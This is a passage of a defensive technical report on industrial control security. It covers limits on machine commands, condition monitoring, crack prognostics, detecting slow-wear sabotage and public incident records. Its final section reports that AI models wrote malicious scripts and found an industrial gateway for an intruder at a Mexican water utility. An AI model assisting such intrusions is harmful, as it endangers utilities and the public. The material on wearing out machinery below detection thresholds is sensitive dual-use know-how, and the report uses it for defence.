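### Wrong models, false blocks and too many parts

Several of these limits depend on a model that may be wrong or out of date. In one *DC-TORQ* test, the fast method overestimated the torque at resonance by about a fifth compared with a detailed simulation. Replacing one generator with an inverter changed the other machines' torsional frequencies by at most about 0.02 Hz, but reduced one mode's damping by 17%. A forbidden band is therefore likely to stay in the right place when the grid changes, but the permitted amplitude inside it may need revision. Recalculation can be quick, since once the model was ready, the fast method covered 565 frequencies in under a second, while the detailed simulation took almost six hours for 101.

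Reference governors can allow for errors of a known size. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) proves that its version satisfies every constraint as long as disturbances stay within assumed bounds, though a larger assumed error leaves the operator less room to operate. *Integrated Adaptive Control and Reference Governors for Constrained Systems with State-Dependent Uncertainties* (2022) adds a controller that adapts to the uncertain part of the plant. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) reports that when the model is learned during operation, the previous setpoint may no longer be safe to hold after an update, so the governor must be able to choose one outside the usual interval between the old setpoint and the request.

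False blocks are a risk because harmless events can resemble harmful ones. A single abrupt change in load briefly contains many frequencies. The ten-second average in the Long Island rules greatly reduces the effect of such a change, and the delay does little harm because a shaft's oscillation takes many seconds to build. The rules also require 600 seconds of measured or simulated data for each normal way of running the site, so the owner can find conflicts before connecting. Changes to firmware, control settings or computing algorithms that could affect compliance need 60 days' notice and the utility's approval. This requirement makes sense for a generator, but AI companies may change their training software much more often.

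Interactions between devices are the hardest problem. A plant with 100 devices has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and no engineer can write a rule for each. Limiting a shared physical quantity, such as the pressure in a pipe or the stress in a shaft, covers many combinations at once. Hossain and colleagues' calculation for twelve sites does this, but it relies on a model of all twelve together. Zhang and Rose warn in ERCOT's April slides, *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement* (2026), that demand at several sites may rise and fall together even if each site stays within 10 MW. They promise mitigation if ERCOT finds such cases, whereas the Long Island rules already apply the limits to the combined demand of synchronised sites.

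### Software limits, physical limits and present practice

An intruder can tamper with a dynamic limit in more ways than with a static bound, by resetting its counter or altering its model as well as changing the threshold. An ordinary restart may also erase a count that the software keeps only in temporary memory. The count should therefore be kept on separate hardware that lets it increase but not decrease, and it should record the commands actually sent to the machine. The Long Island rules put the relay at the grid connection and require the owner to tell the utility immediately if the relay is out of service.

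Physical devices such as surge tanks avoid this problem, but replacing one that has become too small is expensive. Many devices depend on both hardware and software. Siemens Energy offers an energy store that can absorb or supply 75 MW within 5 milliseconds, and says it reduces slow swings by up to 99%. Its capacity is physical, but software controls its response. Hardware also has the advantage of speed. Choukse and colleagues note that the reliable power readings on Nvidia's processors arrive every 100 milliseconds, which is too slow to counter a 20 Hz swing, because each cycle lasts only 50 milliseconds.

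Interlocks, minimum times between starts and notch filters are standard practice, and many motor drives let engineers specify speeds at which the motor is not allowed to stay. Turbine owners routinely count starts and equivalent hours, but they use the totals to schedule maintenance and seldom to block a command. Budgets that use an online Miner's sum to restrict a machine exist mainly in research, as do action governors and Hossain and colleagues' method. Reference governors have a longer history but are still far less common in plants than simple limits.

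Utilities and grid operators are only now introducing frequency limits for large loads. PSEG Long Island issued its requirements in February 2026 but still described them as proposed in a presentation that May. ERCOT was inviting comments on the wording of its limits in June.

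## Detecting slow damage by condition monitoring

Dynamic limits depend on models of how equipment wears, so damage can still build up if a model is wrong or no limit covers the situation. Condition monitoring, which measures vibration, temperature, debris and other signs of a machine's health, can catch some of that damage before a part breaks. Finding the cause is harder because deliberate and ordinary wear leave similar marks.

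### What each measurement can miss

| Measurement | Damage it shows well | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration at the bearings | Unbalance, misalignment, worn bearings, cavitation | Twisting of the shaft, cracks in casings and pipes |
| Shaft torsion | Torsional resonance, a shaft that a crack has made less stiff | Worn bearings, worn valves |
| Temperature | Friction, poor lubrication, blocked cooling | Brief shocks, fatigue at normal temperatures |
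| Debris in the oil | Wear in gears and bearings | Cracks that shed no metal, parts that the oil doesn't reach |
| Valve travel | Frequent small movements, sticking | Erosion inside the valve, pressure surges in the pipe |

According to Vibrationdata, an engineering blog, rotating machinery rarely fails without warning, because unbalance, misalignment, bearing defects and similar faults increase vibration first. Those faults shake a machine sideways, but torsional vibration only twists the shaft, so a sensor on the bearing housing may register almost none of it. Feese and Hill (2009), engineers who investigate such failures, write that torsional problems may not become apparent until something breaks. A gearbox is an exception, because it can turn some of the twisting into sideways vibration.

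One of their cases is a gas pipeline station where the flexible coupling between a diesel engine and a compressor kept failing in ordinary service, without any attack. The shaft's lowest torsional natural frequency coincided with the machine's running speed, causing resonance. The original design analysis had misjudged this resonance, assuming the wrong damping and not covering all 22 of the compressor's load settings. The short-term solution was to restrict the speeds and load settings, and the long-term one was a flywheel that moved the natural frequency.

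Engineers can measure torsion by fitting a toothed wheel at each end of a shaft and comparing when their teeth pass a sensor. On a shaft turning at 3,000 rpm, a twist of 0.1° shifts the timing by less than 6 microseconds, so the equipment has to be precise. Turbomachinery International's *Combined Torsional-Lateral Vibration* argues that changes in torsional vibration could reveal a developing crack much earlier than sideways vibration does, and that not routinely recommending such sensors is a common mistake.

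### Monitoring that trips a machine and monitoring that informs maintenance

A protection system and a condition-monitoring system may use the same kinds of sensor for different purposes. A protection system compares each reading with preset thresholds in real time. If vibration crosses a lower threshold, the system alerts staff so they can plan maintenance, and if it crosses a higher one, the system trips the machine. A condition-monitoring system tracks readings over weeks or years, and people decide how to respond.

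Slow damage may stay below both the alert and trip thresholds for a long time. Suppose an idealised pump vibrates at 2 mm/s when new, with an alert at 7 mm/s and a trip at 11 mm/s. If wear adds 0.1 mm/s a week, the alert comes after 50 weeks and the trip after 90. A rule that reports any 50% rise above the original baseline would respond after ten weeks. The baseline has to stay fixed, because it would rise with the wear if staff reset it every month.

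API 670, an American Petroleum Institute standard, sets minimum requirements for machinery protection. *General API 670 requirements for machinery protection systems*, a summary of the 2014 edition by the sensor maker Meggitt, says the protection system must be fully separate from the control system and from condition monitoring. Protection circuits are normally wired rather than wireless, and a fault in one measurement channel must not affect another. The summary lists shaft and casing vibration, shaft position, speed and temperature among the measurements, but not torsion.

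This separation keeps a problem in the monitoring computer from disabling the trip. It gives less protection to the monitoring data, which may travel over the same network as the plant's commands. An intruder on that network who cannot stop a trip might still be able to hide a trend from the maintenance staff.

### Following one crack

The ISO standard *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems* (2025) divides the work into five phases: detecting a problem, diagnosing it, forecasting how it will progress, recommending action and examining the failure afterwards. The forecasting phase, called prognostics, estimates a component's remaining useful life, which is the time or number of cycles before it fails.

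For a fatigue crack, engineers often start from the Paris law, which gives the growth in each load cycle:

d*a* ÷ d*N* = *C* (Δ*S* √(π*a*))^*m*

Here *a* is the crack's length, *N* the number of cycles and Δ*S* the stress range, while *C* and *m* describe the material. A longer crack grows faster because it concentrates more stress at its tip. If *m* is 3 and the stress range stays constant, the number of cycles in which a crack grows from *a*₀ to *a* is

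*N* = *B* (1 ÷ √*a*₀ − 1 ÷ √*a*)

where *B* = 2 ÷ (*C* Δ*S*³ π^1.5).

Suppose an inspector finds a 1 mm crack in an idealised shaft that will break when the crack reaches 25 mm. The shaft goes through 100 cycles a day, and the engineer expects *B* to be 100,000 with lengths in millimetres. The shaft should then last 80,000 cycles, or 800 days. The crack takes 500 days to reach 4 mm but only 300 to grow the remaining 21 mm, so an owner who waits until the crack is obvious loses most of the warning time.

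The steel may crack faster or slower than expected, so the engineer considers three growth rates and at first treats them as equally likely. On day 400 an ultrasonic sensor measures the crack at 3.5 mm, with a standard error of 0.5 mm.

| Growth rate, relative to the expected one | Predicted length on day 400 | Life remaining from day 400 | Probability before measuring | Probability after measuring |
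|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.0 mm | 667 days | 33.3% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2.8 mm | 400 days | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| 1.25 | 4.0 mm | 240 days | 33.3% | 62.3% |

The engineer updates the probabilities by multiplying each by e^(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the gap between the predicted and measured lengths in standard errors, then rescaling them to add up to 100%. For the middle row, the gap is 0.72 mm, or 1.44 standard errors, which gives a factor of 0.35. The average remaining life falls from 436 days to 304. A cautious owner would still plan for 240 days, because the fastest growth rate is now the most likely.

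Working software does the same with thousands of candidates, using a method called a particle filter. *Prognostics 101* (An, Choi and Kim, 2013) is a tutorial that uses a crack as one example. In *Neural Network and Particle Filtering*, Karimian, Moradi and colleagues (2020) used a neural network to estimate a crack's length from ultrasonic signals and updated a Paris-law forecast with the estimates.

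The method can become overconfident because, after several updates, almost all the probability may sit on a handful of candidates, too few to represent the real uncertainty. Kamariotis, Sardi and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *On off-line and on-line Bayesian filtering for uncertainty quantification of structural deterioration* by fitting a smooth distribution to the surviving candidates and drawing new ones from it. In their simulated crack-growth and corrosion problems, the adapted filter was competitive with methods that need far more computing.

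Better statistics cannot remove the uncertainty about future loads. Sankararaman and Goebel, in *Uncertainty in Prognostics and Systems Health Management*, consider it practically impossible to predict failures precisely, and ISO writes that prognosis requires knowing in advance what duties a machine will face. An intruder who controls the commands can change those duties. If the stress range in the example grows by 20% after day 400, the crack grows 1.2³, or 1.73, times as fast, and the remaining 240 days shrink to 139.

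The update can also hide an attack. If someone had made every load swing about 8% larger since the first day, the crack would have followed the bottom row of the table, because 1.08³ is about 1.25. The software would then estimate that the steel cracks easily. Its forecast would be right while the larger swings continued, but the owner would replace the shaft without removing the cause.

### Five extra failures among 200 pumps

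An attack that causes only a few extra failures can be hard to detect by counting failed machines, because the count also varies by chance. Suppose a company runs 200 pumps and an average of 10 normally fail each year. If the failures are independent, the yearly number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of 15 or more failures in a year is about 8%. Five extra failures caused by an attack would therefore not stand out.

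A stricter rule misses more attacks. If the company investigates only when a count at least that high would occur by chance in less than 1% of years, it has to wait for 19 failures. When an attack causes five failures, the total reaches 19 only if at least 14 other pumps fail, which happens in about 14% of years.

Clusters of failures are more informative than the total number. Ten pumps that share a controller would normally have one failure every two years between them. The chance of five or more in one year is about 1 in 5,800. The company has 20 such groups, so the chance that at least one of them has five or more failures in a year is about 1 in 290. Such a cluster is good evidence of a common cause, but the cause could be a faulty batch of seals or unusually heavy use rather than an attack. Analysts faced the same uncertainty about the broken centrifuges at Natanz.

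### Comparing the commands with the damage

Engineers can learn more, without waiting for a failure, by comparing the damage they measure with the damage the logged commands should have caused. They can calculate the expected damage using Miner's sum for fatigue, total travel for a valve or the number of starts for a contactor.

If the predicted and measured damage are both unusually high, the commands account for the wear, and engineers need to find out why the controller issued them. The cause might be an intruder, a jittery learned policy or a change in what the plant is making. If only the measured damage is high, the part may be defective, the model may omit an effect such as resonance, or the machine may have received unlogged commands. If only the predicted damage is high, the model may overestimate the damage, the damage may not be visible yet, or someone may have falsified the measurements.

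Suppose engineers predict from the logs that each of ten pumps on one controller has used 2% of its life in three months, but inspectors find that each has used 3%, which is 50% more. If predictions for a single pump are typically wrong by 20% (one standard deviation), that excess is 2.5 standard deviations, and about one pump in 200 would show it by chance. The average over ten pumps has a typical error of 20% ÷ √10, or 6.3%, so the same excess is nearly eight standard deviations.

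Averaging removes only errors that differ from pump to pump. If the model underestimates wear in every pump of that type, all ten will show more wear than predicted. The engineer can check by running the same comparison on the company's other 190 pumps. If their measured wear matches the predictions, the model is probably sound and the problem is in these ten.

Fatigue is harder to test this way because there may be nothing to measure until a crack appears. Engineers can compare loads instead of damage. A strain gauge on the shaft records the load swings the metal went through, and the log records the swings the controller commanded. A large difference between the two counts would be suspicious even if the shaft looked undamaged. It could also reveal a resonance.

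The test depends on records that the controller cannot rewrite. An intruder who can falsify the readings, as Stuxnet did, and also alter the log can make the two agree. Engineers should therefore keep the log on separate hardware at the actuator's input, as they would the count used for a dynamic limit. The sensors used for the comparison need their own wiring and computer. Periodic inspection with a handheld instrument is slower but much harder to falsify remotely.

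Separate hardware does not help if both sides rely on the same faulty part, such as BC Hydro's miswired voltage transformer. Owners also have to keep the damage model current, because a new impeller or a different liquid changes how much wear each command causes.

### Telling a fault from an attack

The source of a problem is hard to find even when nobody is hiding it. A faulty pump can cause abnormal pressures at the valves connected to it, so the first unusual reading may come from healthy equipment. *Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025) describes finding a root cause as significantly more complex than recognising abnormal behaviour. Its approach, which the study applies only to faults, traces symptoms back through a map of how faults spread between subsystems.

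Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, tried to distinguish faults from cyberattacks in distributed energy systems, where software coordinates equipment such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries. They argue that physical measurements alone are not enough, because noise disturbs methods based on physical laws, and methods that learn from data have few examples of failures. Companies already have analysts combine measurements with computer records by hand, but this takes a long time.

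Their method partly automates it. Software traces how a measurement passes through the control program and influences a command. An analyst then compares the value in the field instrument, the network message and the application's log, and checks the calculations that follow. In one case, all three records held the same abnormal value and the calculations were as expected, which pointed to a fault. In another, the instrument recorded a magnitude of about 1.16 million while the message and the log both contained 1.43 million, which pointed to false data inserted on the way. In a third, all three records held the same normal value but a later calculated value was wrong, which pointed to tampering with the program's memory.

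The method gave the right answer in four of five cases. In the fifth, a fault had caused the failure, but an attacker had also slightly changed the value in the network message. The records no longer agreed, so the method wrongly attributed the failure to false data. Ahsan and colleagues included this case to show how the method can go wrong. Five hand-picked cases cannot establish an error rate, and the researchers plan to build a larger benchmark with an industry partner.

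The approach suits attacks that corrupt data between the instrument and the command. During a within-envelope attack by someone with valid access, all the records could be genuine and consistent, and the approach would probably classify the wear as a fault rather than an attack. Comparing the commands with the damage would work better here, because it would show that the wear came from how somebody ran the machine.

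### How much an undetected attacker could gain

Aftabi, Li and Sharkey (2024), in *An Integrated Cyber-Physical Risk Assessment Framework for Worst-Case Attacks*, calculated how quickly an intruder could wear out a plant while staying below its detection thresholds. They modelled damage as a running total:

*S*(*t*) = *S*(*t* − 1) + *θ*(*x*(*t*)) + *e*(*t*)

*S* is the accumulated damage, *θ* is the wear in one step, which depends on the plant's state *x*, and *e* is random variation. The plant fails when *S* reaches a set level. An optimisation searched for the attack that would cause failure soonest, given limits on the intruder's time and on how many sensors and controllers the intruder controlled.

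The worst-case attacker shortened the time to failure by almost 19% compared with a random attacker, without triggering detection. If a machine lasted 500 days under the random attack, it would last about 405 under the worst one. The 19% figure does not measure how much sooner the plant fails than in normal operation. In the numerical tests, controlling more devices hastened failure more than having extra time did, which supports restricting what each account and computer can reach.

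These results all come from simulation. For their larger example, a model of a boiling-water power plant, Aftabi and colleagues chose the wear parameters at random because real values depend on the type of plant. They also left out uncertainty about whether each step of an intrusion succeeds. The 19% is therefore a sign that an attacker's knowledge of the plant matters, but not a prediction of how much equipment life would be lost at any real plant.

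More sensitive detection greatly reduced the harm. The researchers capped the attacker's changes to signals at five, three or one standard deviations of the normal noise, and at one standard deviation the attack hardly hastened failure. They warn that greater sensitivity also brings more false alarms. Suppose an idealised plant with bell-curve noise takes one reading a minute and raises an alarm whenever the reading strays too far from its expected value. A threshold of one standard deviation would cause about 457 false alarms a day, and operators would soon ignore them. Three standard deviations would cause about four a day, and five would cause one in roughly three years.

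Replacing fixed thresholds with trained detectors does not fully solve the problem of detecting slow damage. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues found in *Baiting AI* (2026) that wear attacks on an industrial testbed lowered the detection rate of neural-network detectors.

Monitoring software can also average readings over time, because slow damage needs a persistent change. If the noise in each reading is independent, averaging 100 readings reduces its standard deviation to a tenth. A constant shift of half the original standard deviation, which no single reading would reveal, then equals five standard deviations of the average. Averaging also cancels oscillations, so the software has to track the number and size of swings separately.

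## Incidents on record and the plant knowledge an attack requires

Public reports describe many intrusions into industrial control systems but very few in which the intruder's commands broke a machine. In the clearest recent case, open valves let liquid refrigerant into the compressors at an Israeli food plant in May 2026. No publicly confirmed attack since Stuxnet has used slow wear or resonance. Attackers may not have tried, since hidden damage can require detailed knowledge of a plant, or they may have succeeded without anyone noticing.

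### How often commands have broken machines

*A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026), by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the Russian company's industrial-security team, counts 163 incidents that victims publicly confirmed in the second quarter of 2026. It describes five attacks on control systems and reports no broken machines in any of them. In one, a student in Taiwan transmitted a railway's own emergency alarm signal, which halted four trains for 48 minutes. In another, intruders breached waterworks in five Polish towns and at some of them gained enough control to change equipment settings, which put the water supply at risk.

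A count of victims' own announcements misses companies that keep quiet. The table therefore includes cases from other sources.

| Case | What the intruder did | Reported damage | Would fixed limits on commands have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli food plant, May 2026 | Fixed several valves open | Three compressors destroyed | No, each position was permitted |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Not established | Spoiled food and fires | Unknown |
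| Danish waterworks, December 2024 | Changed the water pressure | Burst pipes | Possibly, with a maximum on pressure |
| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | Damaged the controllers' own software | Disabled controllers | No, the attack did not use plant commands |
| Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | Tried to erase data | None to machinery | No, for the same reason |
| US fuel tanks, 2026 | Falsified the displayed fuel levels | None | No, only the readings changed |

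### Liquid refrigerant in the compressors

A CO2 refrigeration system compresses the gas, cools it, and lowers its pressure so that part of it turns to liquid. The liquid collects in a tank called the receiver and flows to the cold rooms, where it absorbs heat and evaporates. The compressor then draws the gas back in. Because liquid barely compresses, a compressor built for gas can break if much liquid gets in.

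According to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, the Israeli food producer called in engineers when its cold rooms and freezers began to warm. The engineers expected a mechanical failure but found that someone had reprogrammed the controllers. On the older of the plant's two refrigeration systems, the intruder had changed only setpoints, protection thresholds and alarm limits, and the engineers restored it the same night.

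On the newer system, the intruder also erased the record of which sensor, motor or valve was connected to each of the controller's terminals, so the engineers had to trace every wire in the electrical panel to rebuild it. The intruder had switched the valves that hold pressure in the gas cooler and receiver to manual control and fixed them open. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) adds that the valves to the refrigerated areas were open too, so CO2 circulated freely and liquid reached the compressors. The replacement compressors did not match the originals, and reworking and refilling the system took most of a week.

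A fixed limit on how far each valve could open would not have helped, because each valve has to be able to open fully. The danger came from having several valves open while the compressors ran. An interlock could have stopped the compressors in that condition, and so could a liquid sensor wired directly to their motors. The relief valves opened and vented CO2 to the atmosphere, but they limit pressure and do not keep liquid out of a compressor.

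This was only partly a within-envelope attack, because the intruder had also changed the safety limits and the inputs that report faults. The plant's existing protection might have saved the compressors if it had been left intact. The intruder also locked the operators out by changing the central controller's password.

Both accounts rely on Profero, the security firm that handled the response. Profero blames Cyber Isnaad Front, which it describes as a persona directed by the Iranian state. The destroyed compressors and altered settings are good evidence that the damage was deliberate, but neither account cites independent evidence of who did it.

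### Supermarket freezers at 50 °C

On 11 and 12 October 2026, a cyberattack disrupted refrigeration at several French supermarket chains. *From supermarkets to airports* (Mathur) reports that around 150 Intermarché stores were affected and that Coopérative U confirmed 80. *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (Bosch, 2026) puts the total at about 700. Temperatures reportedly reached 50 °C in some places, which spoiled food and started fires. Intermarché's chief executive estimated the industry's losses at tens of millions of euros in a single day.

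The attackers reportedly exploited weaknesses in controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. The security firm Claroty had drawn attention to flaws in one Danfoss model in August, but by 13 October investigators had not established whether the attackers used those flaws, who they were, or what their aim was. *Russian hackers claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that pro-Russian hackers later claimed responsibility and that 13,000 European systems remain vulnerable. Such groups benefit from publicity, so a claim of responsibility alone is weak evidence. On 2 November, Cooling Post reported a second wave of attacks on supermarkets across Europe.

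None of these reports gives the commands the attackers sent. A freezer that merely stops working warms only to the temperature of the shop, so reaching 50 °C takes a source of heat. That source could have been the defrosting system, which many freezers run briefly to melt ice. If the attackers kept defrosting on for far too long, they used a permitted command that became harmful because of its duration. A fixed limit on the command would then have missed it, but a separate thermostat that cut off the heat could have prevented the fires. This remains a guess until investigators publish what the controllers did.

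### Attacks on controllers instead of machines

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged controllers' firmware (built-in software) and deleted system files, according to Poland's national cybersecurity team (CERT Polska, 2026). The grid operator lost remote contact with the farms, but they kept producing electricity.

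At the heat and power plant, the attackers tried to irreversibly destroy data, but security software blocked them before they could interrupt the heat supply. Losing heat in that weather could have done far more harm than losing a few compressors. Yet the attackers did not need to know how a boiler or turbine fails. Erasing a controller's software takes knowledge of the controller, and the same method works wherever that model is installed.

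CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* says publicly reported attacks have rarely affected both computer systems and physical industrial equipment. A campaign against US infrastructure may be another example, though its effects are less clear. Since at least March 2026, attackers whom US agencies link to Iran have connected to industrial controllers exposed to the internet, copied the controllers' project files and falsified operators' displays. In July, the agencies updated their advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), with guidance on finding malicious changes to reusable blocks of controller code. Such changes could alter the controller's commands as well as what operators see.

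Dataminr, which sells risk intelligence, says the campaign has disrupted industrial processes but that the details are not public, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the commands stayed within the plants' limits. Dataminr counts only two earlier public attacks on process protection or safety, in Ukraine in 2016 and Saudi Arabia in 2017, and says neither achieved its aim. It omits Natanz, where Stuxnet used the centrifuges' protection valves to damage them.

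### Why slow damage may be missing from the record

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has used slow wear, because worn parts look much the same whatever caused the wear. Suppose investigators recognise and publish half of all attacks that wreck a machine at once, but only 5% of those that wear one out. With ten attacks of each kind, the chance of no report would be about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰) for sudden damage and about 60% (0.95¹⁰) for slow wear. So the absence of reports would nearly rule out ten sudden attacks but would be only weak evidence against ten slow ones. The 5% is only an assumption, but even at 20% the chance of no report of slow wear would be about 11%.

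In 2026, researchers at SentinelLabs described fast16, malware whose core components date from 2005. It introduced small errors into engineering simulations, including models of explosions, without any visible sign of a fault. Kaspersky ICS CERT thinks its developers probably used it in practice, since they kept adapting it to new versions of the simulation software. The case shows that sabotage can stay hidden for two decades, but it is not an example of slow mechanical damage because fast16 altered calculations rather than machinery.

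There are also reasons to think slow attacks really are rare. An activist group that wants attention gains little from a pump that fails two years early, and an intruder must keep access for months and risk discovery. Slow damage mainly suits an attacker who needs secrecy, as Stuxnet's creators did. The public record cannot show how many such attackers there are.

### How much an attacker has to know

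Langner held that Stuxnet's tactics are generic, so other attackers could reuse them against other plants. Kaspersky ICS CERT gives a less alarming account of present attackers, calling many of their attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* concludes that attackers are held back by a lack of knowledge about the machinery. It argues that sending a command to a controller is easy, but knowing which valve positions will flood a compressor requires refrigeration engineering.

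Both views can be right because they concern different parts of an attack. Replaying old sensor readings could deceive operators at many kinds of plant. But Stuxnet's creators also had to know which valves to shut in a cascade and how its rotors responded to speed. Little of that knowledge would help someone attack a refrigeration system.

Kaspersky's main example of clumsiness is ZionSiphon, malware designed to raise chlorine levels, flow and pressure at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. Darktrace, the security company that analysed it, found that an error in the code that checks whether a computer is in Israel would make the malware delete itself before it could do any of this. Its code for communicating with industrial equipment was also incomplete. The error that stopped ZionSiphon was an ordinary programming mistake, so Help Net Security goes too far when it attributes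 the whole difference between this failure and the destroyed compressors to knowledge of the machinery.

A scanning campaign provides better evidence that some attackers don't know what they are changing. Between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks recorded attempts to read or change values in controllers at 14,426 internet addresses. More than 3,000 requests were to write new values, all from one source and all starting at the same location in the controller's memory. That location might hold a pump speed in one plant and nothing important in another, so whoever sent the requests probably didn't know what they would change in each plant. Cato did not assess whether the requests had any effect.

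The knowledge required also depends on the kind of harm. The intruders who burst pipes at a Danish waterworks apparently needed very little. Repeatedly restarting a motor doesn't take advanced engineering knowledge either, though hiding the damage is harder. To make a shaft resonate, an attacker would need to know its natural frequency and have enough control over the load. Predicting the damage would also require knowing the shaft's damping. An attacker's lack of plant knowledge protects equipment better against resonance than against crude or repetitive commands.

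### What AI models have supplied so far

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government organisations with the help of two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. One target was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. The industrial-security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from that intrusion, most of them malicious scripts written by the models. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, says that the attacker had shown no previous interest in industrial equipment and had asked Claude to explore the utility's office network.

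Claude's search found a server that linked the office network to the industrial systems. Although the attacker had given Claude no information about industrial control, its output correctly described the server as a valuable target and a route towards the utility's physical operations. Claude then consulted the manufacturer's documentation and generated lists of likely passwords. The automated login attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial systems.

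Accounts differ on how much of this the attacker directed. Dragos writes that Claude independently identified the server and looked for ways into it, while Kaspersky ICS CERT says the attacker instructed it to generate the attack. In either case, the model supplied knowledge that the attacker seems to have lacked. Dragos estimates that it also cut tool development from days or weeks to hours.

In the Monterrey case, recognising the industrial gateway helped the attacker find a way towards the pumps, but it would not have shown how to break one. Help Net Security's conclusion that a model able to recognise such a gateway supplies exactly the knowledge whose scarcity has kept these attacks rare is therefore too strong for this case to support. Dragos judges that current models make industrial systems more visible to intruders but give intruders no new capabilities specific to those systems.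 Its evidence comes from real intrusions, so it shows what attackers have done with models, but not the most that models could do. A test of process knowledge would have to measure whether a model can predict what a command does to the equipment, not only whether it can reach a controller.

Kaspersky ICS CERT expects AI models to eventually supply the engineering knowledge that attackers lack. It argues that industrial companies increasingly use the models for engineering problems, so the models accumulate knowledge that attackers will one day exploit. It does not show that the companies' questions end up in training data. But models may not need those questions to learn general engineering, because textbooks and service manuals already explain, for example, why liquid destroys a compressor.

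Knowledge of a particular plant is harder to get from public text. Some of it is in project files, which contain the control program and can show what each input and output does. Attackers have been copying these files from US controllers, and a model could help an intruder interpret them, so owners have reason to guard the files as carefully as passwords. Other facts, such as a shaft's damping or a pump's wear, may not be written down anywhere, though a model might help an intruder estimate them from the plant's measurements.
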